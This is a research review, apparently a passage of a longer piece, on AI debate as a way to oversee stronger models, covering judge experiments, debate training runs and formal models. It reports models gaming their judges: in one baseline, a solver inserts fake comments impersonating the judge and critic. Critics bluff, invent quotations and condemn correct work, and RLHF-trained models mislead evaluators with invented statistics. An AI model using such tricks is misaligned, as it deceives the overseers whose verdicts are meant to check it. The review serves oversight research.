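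Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped one of the first two judges slightly and had no clear effect on the other. The researchers suggest that judging debates is less familiar to models because developers train them to answer questions directly, and that some training in judging might help. Neither the judges nor the debaters had been trained for their roles.

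More persuasive debaters produced only slightly more accurate verdicts. The effect was clearest when the judge relied on the debaters for information from a hidden article. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the debaters were hard to tell apart in persuasiveness or in their effect on accuracy.

### Consultants who must defend a wrong answer

As in the story experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so debate's advantage over consultancy is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a model knows the right answer to 90 of 100 questions. A judge who always believed the model would be right about 90 times if the model chose its own answers, but only 50 times if the experimenters assigned them. Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) qualifies debate's advantage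 in the published experiments in the same way, and notes that in ordinary use a person is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a fairer baseline:

1. The consultant picks an answer.
2. It writes a justification.
3. The judge estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and that estimate becomes the consultant's reward in training.
4. After training, the consultant's choice is the final answer.

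Letting the consultant choose which answer to defend means that training rewards even a deceptive consultant for choosing the right answer, provided the best case for that answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one. If the wrong answer is easier to defend, the consultant can choose it every time, whereas assigning answers at random would give the judge the right one half the time.

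Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate, and gave the example of a judge who can understand quotations only if they are in Spanish. In a debate, the judge has to guess whenever the decisive quotation is in another language. A consultant who doesn't know about this limitation does best by always choosing the right answer, in case the judge can read the evidence for it.

One reader objected that a consultant could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate, the judge would see both proofs and could accept only one. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, but thought that when this would start to matter was an open question. Another reader, who had worked on the earlier experiments, defended assigned answers as a research tool. If a consultant is right 90%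 of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, so it is hard to tell what the method contributes.

To compare the open versions, Kenton and colleagues selected the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen, and measured how often judges in debates sided with that answer. On text questions where judges saw the same evidence as the model, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges usually agreed with the open consultant, whether it was right or wrong. In debates, they were slightly less accurate than with an open consultant when the model had chosen correctly, and much more accurate when it had chosen incorrectly.

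Two judges can have the same overall accuracy but differ in how many of an adviser's mistakes they catch. Suppose an adviser is right on 84 of 100 questions. One judge accepts all its answers and scores 84%. Another wrongly rejects 10 of the right answers but catches 10 of the 16 wrong ones, and also scores 84%. The second judge would be much more useful for training, because the first would reward every mistake. Debate can therefore be useful even when it does not raise a judge's overall accuracy, although Kenton and colleagues found that weaker judges were less accurate overall with open debate than with open consultancy.

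### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), lets both debaters choose their positions. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker model from the same family decides whether the solution is right. In the open consultancy baseline, only the proposer speaks. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids.

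The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For each verdict, "right" and "wrong", they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and averaged the two results. For the verdict "wrong", precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that it rejected. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%.

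Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14.0 points for a Gemini pairing, 15.7 for a Claude pairing and 14.0 for the larger of two Qwen pairings. With simpler instructions to the judge, the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. The other two pairings showed no significant effect. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, added mathematics problems and published scores for all the formats:

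| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
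| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

*Scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.*

The first three rows are the best evidence for debate, because in them the judge also did better with debate than with the solution alone. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than with the solution alone. The post counts this result as another success for debate. The judge did worse with consultancy because hearing one side defend its solution made the judge too agreeable.

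In the three pairings that gained on code and logic, the benefit came mostly from catching mistakes. Judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic could give judges something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail. On the programming problems, hearing from two independent consultants instead of one did not help as much as hearing from a critic.

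Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw the solution alone. In the two code pairings that did not gain, the critic had almost no such advantage. Those judges also largely stopped checking for themselves once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in the two formats without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarised what the critic said. Models found checking easier than solving in every pairing, so that difference does not explain why debate helped in only some of them.

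With only five pairings, this rule is plausible but not established. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking disappeared together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. The pairings that gained were also the most capable. It is unclear how independent the successful judges were. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, but Elasky and colleagues concede that judges were probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

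A commenter who had worked on earlier debate research suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate because it gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. The researchers replied that plain accuracy had also risen, by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points in the three successful pairings on logic and code. The commenter's other objection, that the critic has no incentive to win, is harder to answer. Without that incentive, the setup resembles a grader with a more capable assistant. The experiment shows that a second opinion can help, but provides little evidence about whether an opponent can constrain a dishonest model.

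Rebuttals made little difference. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of questions. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. In the theory of debate, repeated exchanges allow a limited judge to settle a question too large to check directly. The benefit measured here came from a single critique, so these results are no evidence that exchanges between today's models can do this. Debaters trained to win might make better use of the extra turns.

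### People who begin with the wrong belief

Model judges are easier to test, but the original proposal called for a human judge. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The debaters had no source or answer key that the participants lacked, but they knew much more about the subjects. Each participant chose between two statements, saw one debate or consultancy, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of each started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

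Among people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. These were two of the five groups into which the 507 participants were divided. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and finished 8.8 points above it. Because of the balancing, the starting scores do not show how well ordinary people would do on these questions. The result is an encouraging sign that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy would still be too low to rely on for supervision.

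More confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. Among people who had seen a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident. Combining several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards gave no significant further improvement.

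Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carried over to related questions. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). They nevertheless describe the benefit as transferring, partly because the final score was close to that of the main debate group. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment leaves open whether the correction transfers.

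The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Several of these models began near 85% and two began above 90%, so they had much less room to improve through debate than the people did. This weakens the contrast in the paper's title between humans and "weaker AI models". In another version, the researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions, so it is not closely comparable to a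 mistaken person.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a contested subject, where people's existing opinions can be stronger. It asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics was not significant. GPT-4o had reference sources to cite, so this experiment falls between those with hidden evidence and those with visible evidence.

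Judge accuracy also depended heavily on which answer a consultant was assigned. Pooling the published figures gives an accuracy of about 84% when consultants defended the truth, well above debate's 70.1%, and about 37% when they defended a falsehood. If people had responded the same way to answers that consultants chose themselves, consultants who chose correctly a little over 70% of the time would have matched debate. Rahman and colleagues did not test this, and questions that a consultant gets wrong by itself may be harder to judge. Still, the calculation suggests that much of debate's lead came from consultants who had been told to defend wrong answers.

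### What a judge needs in order to benefit

Very weak judges gained little in these experiments, and some became less accurate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method meant to make the judge's task easier. Two expert models that disagreed about a question looked for the underlying point they disagreed on, and either could change its answer. The test used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. Averaged over two weak judges, accuracy was 62.1% with this method, 49.2% with debate and 57.0% when the judge read both experts' independent arguments.

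The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607, so the method was essentially as accurate as the experts' consensus. Always following the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6% on the same questions. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, but two dishonest models could agree on a false answer and neither would challenge it. The study is better evidence that weak judges struggle with debates than that cooperation can replace supervision. The method's advantage was largest for the weakest judges, and in another test with one pair of experts, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

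A judge can choose the wrong answer even when the honest debater argues correctly. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 of the logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. They also examined 12 failures on questions about common misconceptions. In 6 of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer.

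Debate helped most when the critic could make a claim that the judge had not worked out but could check. The judge did not have to be good at solving the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, compared with 62.5% for the model it was judging, yet it gained 14 points from debate. Testing a proposed rule against a puzzle's examples is much easier than working out the rule. Judges that could already answer most of the questions had little to gain, and judges that could not follow the check could not benefit from it.

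Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks what it is told, before using debate to supply rewards. Both are easy to measure on code and logic puzzles, where a program can confirm the right answer. On questions nobody can answer reliably, developers could not measure the critic's advantage directly and would have to assume it carried over from easier questions.

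## Training models to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most later experiments only instructed existing models to argue. Training a model to win debates might teach it to choose answers that survive criticism, or to fool one particular judge. The few teams that have trained debaters found signs of both.

### One step of training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's study from August 2026, one model plays both Alice, who solves mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticises the solutions. A training step has five parts:

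1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If Alice wins six of the eight, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
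5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring solutions and critiques more likely.

The algorithm compares the scores of several critiques of the same solution, and it also compares several solutions to the same problem. Training never changes the judge, and the rewards do not depend on the true answer. After training, the model answers without a debate, as in the 2018 proposal, so only Alice's first solution is used.

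### First attempts with hidden stories

In a progress update from Anthropic, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers. Over 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of every strength, so the improvement came from the judge's training. Stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts.

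Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find a link between debate training and judge accuracy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates before a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which they had tuned on human verdicts and then left unchanged. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with versions that had only learned to imitate transcripts. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

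Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with consultancy. When they read arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, they were right 75% of the time, although neither consultant had seen the other's argument. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides, and replies to the opponent added little. Training against an opponent did seem to change what the models learned. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before training, and the ones that persuaded the training judge also persuaded an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the training judge's quirks.

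Both experiments assigned the debaters their answers, so one debater in every pair was rewarded for defending a false answer. Neither experiment could show whether training made a model's own answers more accurate. Later experiments let one debater propose an answer and measured how often that answer was correct.

### Better proposals despite a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that the DeepMind researchers discuss alongside their own. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote and criticised solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters judged them. In the longer version, the proposer, which wrote the solution, could answer the critique, and the critic then made a final statement. For comparison, Wells and colleagues trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the correct answers.

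With the Llama judge, proposals became more accurate in every run. The gain was largest with the true answers and smallest without a critic, with both versions of debate in between. But after about 50 steps of the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotive language. It also agreed at first that a proposal looked correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut, and then denounced it in the final statement.

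Proposals can improve even while the judge gets worse, because training compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct proposals, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. Training stops favouring correct proposals only when the judge accepts both kinds equally often.

These results are preliminary because they come from one run of each method, and the team had put more work into the instructions for debate than for the version without a critic. When a copy of the Qwen model was the judge, the methods performed about equally well, probably because that judge was almost always right at the start, but it gradually came to reject correct proposals more often.

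### Selecting arguments as a substitute for training

Gould and colleagues (2026), at Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by selecting from many samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. A weaker Qwen model scored the results. The researchers could optimize the proposer by picking the best-scoring of several solutions, and the critic by picking the critique that most reduced a solution's score. The main results cover 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

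On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, although the judge rated the chosen solutions more highly. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the decline. Rebuttals helped further on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference to accuracy. In a follow-up comment, a member of the team reported that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest usually added little.

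One published critique shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A program used a formula for the expected length of a random walk that visits every point of a branching network. The critique tested the formula on a network with two branches of length one, and claimed that the walk takes 4 steps on average while the formula gives 6. The true average is 5, so the formula was wrong, but the judge rejected the program outright because of a counterexample that also had the wrong average.

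Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that the critic may not need training, but they are inconclusive. The estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit from training. The critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which made the judge suspicious. Finally, the method selects separately for each problem, so it cannot reveal a trick that a model would learn on one problem and use on all the others.

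The DeepMind researchers found evidence that such tricks matter. Rewards from an AI judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards based on true answers did, probably because the same trick can fool the judge on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

The DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it. In the baseline, Alice received rewards from the same judge but had no opponent. Another run based rewards on the true answers to estimate the ceiling on performance.

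To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 77%, but its MCC is only 0.26 because it accepts most of the wrong solutions. The researchers counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

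| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Before rounding, debate gained 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points out of a possible 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67, which gives a PGR of 0.45. This baseline is demanding because it is the best result of ordinary training with the judge. Measured from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, the PGR would be 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for training without an opponent.

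The estimate of 0.45 is imprecise because a one-point error in debate's accuracy would change it by about 0.21, and because the ceiling comes from a single run. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak was really higher at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is too confident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Why stability matters more than the peak

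Without an opponent, Alice's rewards kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because debate is meant for tasks where nobody has the true answers. The DeepMind researchers needed an answer key to find the baseline's peak. Developers without one would see the rewards rise but would not know when to stop training.

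In the baseline, Alice learned a blatant trick, which was to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterwards. Alice answered 128, wrongly assuming that letter 9 would always come first. Her solution included invented remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge was satisfied, and the real judge agreed with her. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type other letters before it arrives.

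The judge also became more superficial during baseline training, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar failure when models train on their own judgments without a reference answer.

Alice did not develop these tricks in the debates with the standard judge, though shortcuts remained. In one debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression using a value the expression could never take. Bob used fewer than 100 words to explain why it couldn't, and the judge checked the point and ruled against Alice.

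Slower learning alone could have delayed the hacking in the debate runs, which used a learning rate a quarter as large as the baseline's and trained Alice's solutions on only half of each batch. To test whether learning had settled, the researchers matched Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other. Both improved at first, then their win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training. This suggests that accuracy had levelled off rather than still rising slowly, but a baseline that learned equally slowly would be a cleaner test. The matches also showed no clear sign of the players cycling through the same strategies, which Irving and colleagues had worried about.

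### Why Bob needed a word limit

In early runs with no length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins no matter what Alice writes, good and bad solutions earn nearly the same reward, so Alice has little to learn from.

The researchers then penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though he could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept training stable, and the researchers tested none above 150. But some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may keep the judge from learning about important flaws. The researchers believe that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

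Even with the limit, Bob raised trivial objections and demanded that the judge reject the solution. The default instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and Bob often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the rewards had overridden the instructions. This effect was helpful when the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, since training brought accuracy back to about the usual peak. They describe this as a mild test because ignoring an instruction is probably easier than unlearning a goal.

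In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed constantly and invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice rebut him made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy debate had reached with the standard judge. Rebuttals had made no difference with the standard judge, and little difference in the prompted debates on code and logic. They may matter most when a judge cannot spot a false accusation by itself.

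Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and the researchers concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic was enough. But a long training run gives Alice time to learn how to get past a critic that never changes, and picking the best of ten or twenty solutions may not apply enough optimization pressure to expose that problem.

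### Why one judge held up and another did not

The two mathematics experiments differed in several ways that could explain why only one judge remained reliable:

| | Wells and colleagues | Google DeepMind, main version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private reasoning |
| Debater's starting ability | Had largely mastered the problems | Solved just under two-thirds |
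| Length of each critique | Up to 768 tokens, over 500 words | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic |
| Judge's reliability | Fell as it rejected correct proposals | Stable for much longer |

The word limit is the best-supported explanation, because the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed its judge when it had no limit. Speaking last probably helped both critics, but it cannot explain the difference between them.

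The difficulty of the problems may also have mattered. If nearly every solution is correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real mistakes to report and must rely on false objections. In the DeepMind experiment, about a third of the early solutions were wrong, so Bob could often win by finding a mistake.

The stronger judge also checked Alice's solution step by step. This fits *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which found that debate helped only when judges checked the critic's claims. When the DeepMind researchers weakened their judge, its reliability fell faster. But a strong judge was not enough, since Bob beat the standard judge in runs with no word limit. Neither team varied all these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

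### Whether a misleading critic matters

In the post announcing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team compares Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. Even if Bob lies, debate has worked as intended if Alice's first solution is correct and well-behaved. The team still found Bob's tactics discouraging and wants to reduce them.

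The accuracy results partly support this view. Wells and colleagues' proposals improved while the critic misled the judge. In a DeepMind run with the weakened judge, Bob was told to mislead and kept inventing errors throughout training, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as usual. False objections do limited damage if wrong solutions remain easier to attack than correct ones.

It is hard to know whether that condition holds. Both teams could measure accuracy because they had the true answers. Without those answers, developers might notice that Bob was winning every debate, but subtler judge hacking would be harder to see. Carro and colleagues raise a similar concern about fully automated training, since debate did not reliably improve their model judges.

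The judge's mistakes also matter in theory, because a few wrong verdicts can lead a debater to make many more mistakes of its own. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters that don't know how the judge decides and have to learn from its verdicts. They constructed problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes in the long run. The constructed problems are worst cases, so they don't predict what happens to a typical language model.

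Lechner and colleagues also found problems that cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes, but that opposing debaters can never learn to solve. However, cooperation requires both debaters to want the right answer, and debate was supposed to work without assuming that.

Debate training could also teach models the kind of bad habit it is meant to prevent. The DeepMind team's main hope is that accurate rewards will stop models from learning habits, such as tampering with tests, that could spread to other behaviour. But Alice and Bob are the same model, so every reward for a successful bluff by Bob also trains the model that developers will use. Separate models would avoid this but would need twice the memory. The team leaves the effect of debate training on deception and scheming to future work, so it is not yet known whether a model that learns to bluff as Bob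 also becomes more willing to bluff as Alice.

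## The prediction that debate rewards persuasion over truth

Some critics learn to win with emotive language or invented quotations, as sceptics of debate expected from the start. The sceptics predicted that a contest for a judge's approval would reward persuasion, and that true arguments would have no reliable advantage. Different versions of this prediction blame different weaknesses in the judge, and the evidence for each version differs.

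### Who made the prediction

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, were among the first to raise the concern that it could reward persuasion over truth. They pointed to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of by its logic. A debate follows a single line of argument, so the honest debater's case may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. If the other debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the honest debater may be unable to change the judge's mind.

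In another version of the prediction, well-made arguments can persuade even an unprejudiced judge to accept a false answer. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey wrote in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) that on some questions "misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to defeat the correct answer." One of their examples was which of two immigration policies is better for society.

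By 2021, critics on AI safety forums were arguing that persuasion was likely to improve faster than honesty, because developers can train a system to persuade by asking raters whether it convinced them, but need experts to check its explanations if they want to train it to explain things correctly. An evolutionary argument against this worry is that strangers would have exploited people who were easy to manipulate, so a brief exchange with an untrusted party should seldom change anyone's mind about something important.

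The bluntest version is that lay judges cannot follow expert disputes at all. One forum critic asked how someone who can't grasp calculus after years of trying could tell good arguments from bad ones about the Poincaré conjecture, a topology problem that took mathematicians about a century to solve. Irving and colleagues had a milder worry. They imagined a 100-statement debate in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. Such a judge could still reach the right verdict in theory, but they thought people might make more mistakes.

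### The answer that an opponent can expose rhetoric

Irving and colleagues replied that neither debater has to lie, because both may defend the same answer. They hoped that a debater who found subtle arguments and objections would be more convincing than one who was best at "misleading salesmanship". Judges would be told to punish any misleading statement that the opponent exposed, even if the original question remained unsettled.

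They also foresaw how this might fail. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading. Under the rules Bob should lose, but the judge may still believe the powerful point.

For belief bias, they suggested selecting better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote. Carro and colleagues found some support for voting. Their human judges were most accurate when the researchers combined their verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence. Discussion among model judges was less reliable. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

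Supporters and critics of debate disagree about what should happen as debaters get better at winning. If opponents can expose rhetoric, greater skill should help the honest debater more, and judges should become more accurate. But if skill is mostly rhetoric, it helps both debaters equally, and judges' accuracy should fall towards chance. It could fall below chance if the false answers fit the judges' prejudices.

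### A formal model of when truth wins

Kovařík and Carey analysed a deliberately simple game they called feature debate. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is the value of a quantity f that depends on some of them.

1. Both debaters see every feature, and each states an answer, a₁ or a₂.
2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, N each. They don't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it.
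3. The judge starts with accurate odds for each possible world, updates them after every turn, and ends with an estimate f̂.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins. Debater 1's score is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and debater 2's is the negative of that.

The judge makes only one mistake, which is to ignore the fact that the debaters chose the features strategically.

The true answer wins if f depends on at most N features, because either debater alone could reveal all of them. With N + 1 relevant features, the final answer can be off by 1, the largest possible error, and for some questions the average error is 1/2.

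One of their examples shows how a dishonest debater can win by stalling. In everyday terms, suppose Alice correctly says that a bridge is safe. Bob reveals an unlikely problem, a cracked bolt, and the judge's estimate of the probability that it is safe drops to zero. Alice can answer by revealing an equally unlikely fact, that a steel plate makes the bolt unnecessary, but this uses one of her turns. Suppose each problem takes one turn to raise and two to answer. If both debaters have ten turns, Bob can truthfully raise ten problems but Alice can answer only five, so the judge wrongly concludes that the bridge is unsafe.

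Truth does better when every argument is an independent piece of evidence. The arguments' strengths, measured in log-odds, then add up, and each debater does best to use the strongest ones first. But the falsehood can still win a short debate. Suppose 20 arguments of strength 1 favour the truth and three of strength 2 favour a falsehood. The falsehood leads 6 to 3 in a debate with three turns each, but the truth leads 10 to 6 in one with ten turns each. Debaters score by matching the judge's final belief, so in the shorter debate both would do best to state the wrong answer from the start.

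The model shows that the most persuasive answer can be false even when there is no rhetoric and the judge is nearly ideal. Kovařík and Carey suspected that such failures might become normal with a biased judge, but they left that case to later work. They also suggested a practical test: if swapping the speaking order makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably not favoring the true answer.

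### Persuasion without an opponent

The experiments by Wen and colleagues show what might happen when nobody argues back. In addition to the work on programs described earlier, they trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One training reward was modeled on the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about such passages. The other came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. The 35 people who evaluated the model's answers had three minutes and could consult the passage.

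Training barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators accepted many more of their wrong answers afterwards. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward based on passage judgments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward. The evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training, so they don't seem to have become careless. In one case, the trained model invented quotations full of statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The evaluator agreed with its wrong answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

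These results are in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The incentive to mislead remains, but it is now much less clear how strongly ordinary training pushes models to do so. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore an unreliable baseline for evaluating debate.

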